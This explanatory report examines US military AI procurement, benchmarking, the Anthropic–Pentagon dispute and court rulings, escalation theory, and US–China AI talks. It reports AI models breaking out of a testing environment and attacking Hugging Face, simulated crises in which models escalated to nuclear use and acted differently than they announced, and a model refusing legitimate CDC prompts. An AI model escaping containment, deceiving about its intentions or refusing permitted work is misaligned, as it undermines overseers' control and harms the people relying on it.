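A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says that the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks and relies too much on vendor-led tests. It proposes that the department run its own benchmarks before it buys a model and keep running them while the model is in use. The CDAO would hold the tasks and results in one place, so that a command in Europe could see how a model had done in the Pacific.

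The extra $10 million requested in the memo is less than a tenth of one percent of the department's 2026 budget for autonomy and AI. It is probably too little to cover every command, but it would pay for a useful start.

Experts haven't agreed on how often to repeat the tests. For a frontier model, a sensible minimum is every time the version changes. The California court found that a deployed Claude model can't degrade or change by itself, so testing the same copy on the same tasks every week would be mostly wasted effort. But a model that did well on last year's maps and enemy equipment may do badly on this year's, so a new mission should also trigger a test.

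The memo also proposes testing people and AI together. It cites a military research program on air combat in which test pilots could override an AI pilot. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that a benchmark of the model alone would not have revealed.

### Is delay a safeguard?

The wait for a military model might work as a safety measure, though nobody designed it as one. Millions of civilians use a new model first and find many of its faults. When OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment in July 2026, the department was still preparing ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, so it could take the incident into account. It is also easier for a force to reject a model it hasn't yet adopted than to remove one it already uses. The department needed seven months to remove Claude.

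The record suggests that earlier civilian use offers little protection. Civilians don't test a model on classified intelligence or strike plans, so they won't find the faults that matter most in that work. The wait can also be shorter for more sensitive uses. GPT-5.2 reached the Secret and Top Secret clouds in 35 days, while GPT-5.4 took about six months to reach a portal for unclassified office work. The two figures measure different stages, but anyone designing delays for safety would try to make the wait longer for classified use.

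The strike on the school in Minab is stronger evidence that delay alone doesn't help. Project Maven was almost nine years old by then, and Claude had been on a classified network for nearly 16 months, yet nobody had made sure that Maven's users knew it wouldn't catch an outdated target file. Another six months would have made no difference unless somebody had used them to check that users knew this.

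The opposite argument is that delay leaves staff with older, weaker models and drives them to unapproved tools. The first point is true, but how much it counts against testing depends on what causes the delay. At METR's current rate, the length of task that new models can manage grows by about 14 percent during a three-week test. It grows by a factor of about three over the six months that GPT-5.4 took, and most of that time can't have gone to grading the model's answers. The argument therefore supports shortening the queues much more than skipping the test.

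There is less support for the claim that shorter tests would keep staff on approved tools. Staff did use unapproved tools before GenAI.mil existed, but the department was still warning about unapproved tools six months after the portal opened. The official who told Vincent they worked faster at home with Claude blamed features missing from GenAI.mil. A newer model on the same portal wouldn't have supplied those features. The department could probably do more to keep staff on approved tools by connecting those tools properly than by shortening tests.

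### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

A supplier can also limit what an armed force does with a model by training the model to refuse certain requests or by writing limits into the contract. Contract limits can take effect without a waiting period, but the supplier has the most leverage when the customer wants the next version.

In the fall of 2025, while discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language for three months. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable"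 but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that using the Act implied the company was essential to national security, while the supply-chain label implied it was a danger to it.

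The Pentagon argues that decisions about military use belong to Congress, which makes the laws, and the elected president, who commands the armed forces, because a company answers to neither voters nor soldiers. If the company can forbid a lawful use, a commander may not know during an operation whether the software will keep working. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Refusals have interfered with government work before. In 2025 the ordinary commercial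 version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's limits came from knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, and that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the company told the department that it did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned.

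The department's own rules could replace the weapons ban better than the surveillance ban. Directive 3000.09 already requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons, though the deputy secretary can waive the review and the department can rewrite the directive, which is internal policy. On surveillance, the remaining check is the law, which Anthropic considers out of date. The Pentagon is right that a company is an odd substitute for Congress, but Congress hasn't settled either issue.

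The bans were also a weak form of oversight. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or how it used Claude, and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The special version for national security users recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores. A breach would probably have become known only if a contractor, a soldier or a journalist had disclosed it.

### Two laws and two courts

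Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. Hegseth's department had justified its decision in a four-page memorandum and conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban, according to a Reuters report in Defense News, but wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor.

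The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

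The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law to cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and argues that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, but its worry is plausible, because the law now treats a contractor that openly enforces an agreed limit much like a saboteur.

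The rulings also differ on what testing can do. Anthropic said it had no way to access a deployed model and switch it off, and Lin noted that the government's record didn't explain why testing each new model would fail to reveal hidden biases. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber." If a supplier might hide something in the next version, the department has a strong reason to test every version from every supplier thoroughly, and a 30-day deadline makes that harder.

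On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The department had already replaced Claude, so a victory for Anthropic would mostly affect what the next supplier dares to ask for.

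### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI completed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, says the signed contract forbids using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound much like the ones that got Anthropic blacklisted. They may only restate what law and department policy already require, which would make them compatible with "all lawful uses," or the department may have trusted OpenAI more.

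The answer may be in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, but the public can't read the relevant section. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing the government. In the February version of OpenAI's contract, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks.

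In another document, the department asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates." *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the department removed the clause after the company rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it printed the company's denial in full. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows that the department wanted fewer limits inside the model as well as in the contract.

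The 2025 contracts also gave the laboratories a role in oversight. All four companies agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models, which they know better than anyone else, so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products, and called for independent assessment. The department signed these contracts within weeks of ordering the cut to its independent test office.

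OpenAI's contract also places company engineers with military units to help staff use the system. These engineers may notice misuse that Anthropic would have missed because it couldn't see the department's prompts. But their job is to make the system work, and the public documents don't show whether they could report a breach or what would happen if they did.

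## What do these delays mean for the risk of escalation?

Slow absorption probably reduces the risk that a state will attack now because it expects a rival to be much stronger soon. It gives less protection against wars that begin with misjudgment, accidents or rushed decisions. It gives hardly any protection in cyber operations, because specialist teams may be using a new model within weeks of its release, or even before it. The evidence for these claims is mostly theory and simulation, since no two major powers have fought each other with frontier models.

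### Attacking before a rival gets stronger

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always a deal that would leave both better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out reasons why states might still fail to reach such a deal. One reason is the commitment problem, where a state may later have an incentive to break the deal and no higher authority can make it keep its word. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power make this problem dangerous.

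Suppose a weaker state is growing stronger. It can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but its rival has little reason to believe the promise and may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. Powell's simplest version assumes that power shifts only once, that both states know how far it will shift, and that they care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state then attacks if

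s × (1 − d) > d

where s is the rise in the other state's chance of winning a war, and d is the share of whatever is at stake that a war would destroy. The left side is the gain from fighting now instead of later, and the right side is the cost of fighting.

If a war would destroy 10 percent of what is at stake, s has to be more than about 11 percentage points, because 0.9 × s must exceed 10. If AI lifted the rising state's chances from 40 percent to 60 percent in a single year, s would be 20 points, well above that threshold. If the state's armed forces took five years to absorb the same AI, its chances would rise by four points a year, which is well below it.

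A patient government also thinks about later years, so checking one year at a time isn't enough. The table extends the example to include those years. If the declining state attacks now, it has a 60 percent chance of winning and keeping 90 percent of the prize, so an attack is worth 54 percent of the prize. If the declining state waits, the rising state will eventually be able to get the same 54 percent by force and won't settle for less. But a share that starts in five years is worth less today than one that starts next year, so the declining state can keep more in the meantime.

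| How the 20-point shift arrives | Value of a benefit one year later | Attacking now is worth | Waiting is worth at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | 95% | 54% | 49% | Attack |
| Over five years | 95% | 54% | 58% | Wait |
| Over five years | 99% | 54% | 49% | Attack |

Slow absorption removes the reason to attack in the second row but not in the third, where the government cares almost as much about the distant future as about today. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) also found, more generally, that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. So slow absorption reduces the risk of attack only if governments are somewhat short-sighted, as many are.

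Nobody has a good estimate of how many points AI adds to a country's chance of winning a war, but twenty is generous for anything in use today. A chatbot that drafts leave policies adds almost nothing. AI inside weapons might add a lot, but armed forces take longest to absorb it.

The damage a war would do matters even more. If a war would destroy half of what is at stake, the shift would have to exceed 100 percentage points to give a state reason to start it, which is impossible. On this model, two nuclear powers that expect a war to go nuclear have no reason to start one over AI. One of them might still be tempted to attack if it believed that AI would let it destroy the other's nuclear weapons first, or that the fighting would stay limited.

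*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why a rising state doesn't calm its rival by limiting its own future strength. States have done this before by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programs. AI is hard to limit in this way because the same model can summarize a budget and rank targets, and because a rival can't inspect software on a classified network as easily as it can photograph a demilitarized zone.

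### A lead that won't last

The calming effect also depends on both sides being slow. If one military takes seven months to bring a planning tool into routine use and its rival takes 34, the faster one leads for 27 months.

In Powell's terms, the leader is now the state about to decline, because its advantage will shrink when the rival catches up. With the same 10 percent cost of war, a lead worth 15 points could give a patient government a reason to attack before losing it, but a lead worth five points could not. The slower side should want to avoid a crisis until it has caught up.

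A government could act on a lead only if it knew that it had one, how large it was and how long it would last. Most militaries don't know how much their own staff use AI, let alone how much other militaries do. The lead could also disappear suddenly if the rival bought a finished product from a third country, as NATO did with Maven.

### Rivals see announcements

Foreign analysts can see when a company releases a model, how quickly the Defense Department says it wants to deploy it, and how many people have logged on to GenAI.mil, but not how often a brigade's planners rely on it. Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day." An analyst in Beijing who took him literally would have counted three times as many daily users as a more careful official estimated in September. American analysts have a similar problem with Chinese procurement notices.

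A government that overrates its rival may attack to stop a threat that doesn't exist. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarizes an article in which the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq this way. The Bush administration believed Saddam Hussein had a nuclear program, but he did not. Debs and Monteiro think such uncertainty explains preventive war better than the classic commitment problem does. If they are right, published figures on military AI deserve more attention than the actual pace of absorption, because a rival reacts to what it believes.

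A government can also overrate itself, since its leaders read the same user counts. In *Rationalist Theories of War*, Slantchev (2014) treats mutual optimism, where both sides expect to do well, as a cause of war separate from shifts in power. Suppose two evenly matched states each think they have a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 10 percent of the prize. Each expects to get 54 percent of the prize by fighting, and no deal can give both that much. If each put its chances at 55 percent, it would expect 49.5 percent, and an even split would satisfy both.

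Officials have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their forces can do. The department benefits from impressive figures when it asks Congress for money or wants to deter an enemy, and it hides its best cyber tools. But governments also have spies and intercepted messages, and probably don't judge their chances in a war by chatbot usage figures. Overrating a rival may just make a government more careful. The danger of misjudgment is greatest before a war and early in it, because fighting reveals what each side can do. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that both sides in an insurgency typically understand each other quite accurately after a few years.

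### Fielding a system too early

A government that thinks its rival is moving faster may cut its own testing to keep up. Hegseth's January memorandum publicly put speed first, and a rival's planners who read it may decide that they don't have time for long tests either.

Another month of testing might catch a software error that would otherwise lead to an exchange of fire. Suppose a warship's new software mistakes a surveillance aircraft for an attacking one, and the crew shoots it down. The crew may realize within minutes that the software was wrong, but the other country would know only that it had lost an aircraft, and it might retaliate.

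Fear of a rival is only one reason for limited testing. The US Navy left sonar tests unfinished long before anyone worried about a race in language models. An error also doesn't necessarily lead to escalation. The strike on the school in Minab happened in a war that had already started, against a much weaker opponent. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* similarly points out that AI has so far served mainly militaries with overwhelming advantages, such as those of the United States and Israel, or countries like Ukraine that are trying to hold off a larger enemy. That record provides little evidence of how the United States and China would respond to each other's mistakes.

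### Less time to decide

AI that helps with targeting and planning speeds up the staff's work, which can help or hurt the person who has to decide. Suppose a president has an hour to answer an attack and the staff need 45 minutes to prepare options, leaving 15 minutes to think. If AI cuts the preparation to 20 minutes, the president has 40 minutes to think.

That gain disappears if the enemy also speeds up. If the president now expects another attack in half an hour and preparing the options takes 20 minutes, the president has only ten minutes to think, less than before either side had AI. The president may also know less about where the options came from, because fewer people worked on them.

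Faster targeting could also increase the advantage of striking first. Powell shows that this advantage can have the same effect as a shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first. In his model, peaceful deals stop being stable when a state's chance of winning is too much higher if it attacks than if it is attacked. With a 10 percent cost of war, the limit is again about 11 points. A state with a 56 percent chance of winning if it attacks and a 44 percent chance if it is attacked has a gap of 12 points, just over the limit.

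The first day of strikes on Iran suggests an advantage in going first, but that advantage depended on aircraft and missiles, which AI didn't supply. An opponent with mobile launchers or submarines would also have kept many of its weapons out of reach. The most extreme case, in which machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can follow, is probably some way off. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that a shift to warfare by large swarms of drones would probably come over the next several decades.

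### Cyber operations have the shortest lag

A cyber team can start using a new model almost at once because it doesn't need new missiles, a brigade exercise or a rewritten manual. The team can give the model a copy of the software that a foreign ministry uses and ask it to look for weaknesses. The National Security Agency's reported early use of Mythos is the clearest example.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave this as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead, and the report includes no examples. His claim is therefore better evidence of Washington's view of the problem than of its scale.

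The main risk of escalation comes from not knowing what an intruder wants. A state that finds foreign software in its missile-warning network can't easily tell whether somebody is spying on the network or preparing to shut it down. If AI lets one team break into ten networks in the time it used to take to enter one, its rival will find more intrusions and have less time to interpret each. In a crisis, the intruder may want to use a weakness before the rival's AI finds and fixes it. The weakness gives the intruder another temporary lead, but this one might last weeks instead of years.

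Several things reduce this risk. The same models help defenders repair their software, and disabling a well-guarded system takes more than finding a flaw. Governments have also usually responded to intrusions with sanctions, criminal charges or intrusions of their own, and much less often with bombs. They might not show the same restraint after an attack on nuclear warning systems, and slow military procurement would do little to help.

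### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulated crises to study how language models behave in them. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each run, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

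*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer, more detailed test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see the other's move. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice had been replaced knew about it.

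| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or went beyond a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was, because the accident rule produced both of its all-out wars, though in each case it had already chosen something extreme. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest option any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

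Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change, but the result should still worry anyone who tests military AI. A staff that tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without time pressure would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might have been badly surprised in a real crisis. GPT-5.2 was already available on US classified clouds when Payne published.

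The models also differed enough that replacing one could change the advice a staff gets. Claude was usually reliable at low levels of violence, but once a game turned nuclear, it often did more than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. A military that replaces Claude with ChatGPT because of a contract dispute may not see this as a change in its crisis planning.

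In these games the models made the decisions themselves, and no government is known to have put a model in charge of its nuclear weapons. The games don't show how a staff would use a model's advice. An officer who asks for five options can reject the one that is a nuclear strike. The models were also playing a game that somebody had to win, and they had no voters, families or cities to lose. There were only 21 games, and nobody had people play the same ones for comparison.

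Payne describes a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to an earlier generation of language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and changed their choices a good deal when the scenario was worded differently. They were also poor at imagining how different kinds of people would behave. The study supports some caution about the models' tendencies, but it compares models with people, whereas a real headquarters would have both.

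Keeping a person in the headquarters may help less than it seems to. Rivera and colleagues warn that people with far too much information to process may come to follow a model's advice with minimal thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. The worry is plausible, since some of Maven's users relied on it too heavily before Minab. To test it, researchers would need to give real staffs good and bad advice from a model and see how often they followed each.

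### Has this happened outside a simulation?

None of these works traces a real escalation to how fast a military adopted AI. Fearon's and Powell's models are about power in general, and the simulated crises are invented. US forces used Claude in the Iran war, but the public accounts of AI in that war describe how the United States found and struck its targets. They don't suggest that Washington attacked because it had absorbed AI sooner than Iran or feared Iran would catch up.

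Nothing officials have said about the causes of the strike on the school in Minab suggests that the strike made the war larger. A link between AI adoption and escalation would be hard to detect anyway, because leaders rarely record a change in military software as a reason for going to war.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US-China talks on AI go back to a presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University, and officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Roytburg wrote on 24 September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), that the two governments had just held it. She called it their first,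 presumably counting from Trump's return to office.

Two days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

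The channel could help with accidents. In Payne's games, when a model's move became more violent by accident, this was visible to that model but not to its opponent. A government in that position could call its opponent to explain. But the published sentence that creates the channel doesn't define an incident, so it is unclear whether a government should report a faulty military system, a commercial model that has attacked a foreign company, or both. An attack like the one OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face would be a good reason to call if it hit a Chinese military network.

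A separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries may matter more for armed forces. China and the US plan to sign it, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which described China's one-page statement as light on details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. That seems right, because it would be harder to explain a shot-down aircraft over a channel that nobody had used before.

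Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more. Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Xi had used the same phrase in September (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026), and it covers all AI, with no specific promise about weapons. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

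Bessent's wording also varied within one interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions," but AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." A drone that chooses its own target would break the first rule but might be acceptable under the second if a general had ordered the operation. The difference matters to the United States, whose policy allows such weapons after a review by senior officials.

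Even the stricter version could be easy to satisfy. American officials say that people make the final decisions on strikes, so the strike on the school in Minab would probably have complied with it. Governments may also be tempted to break the rule in a nuclear crisis. Payne cites experiments in which Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because they leave people less control.

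Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Even if they had, compliance would be difficult to check. After a strike, a foreign government can see where the missile landed, but it cannot tell whether an officer studied the target for an hour or approved it in two seconds.
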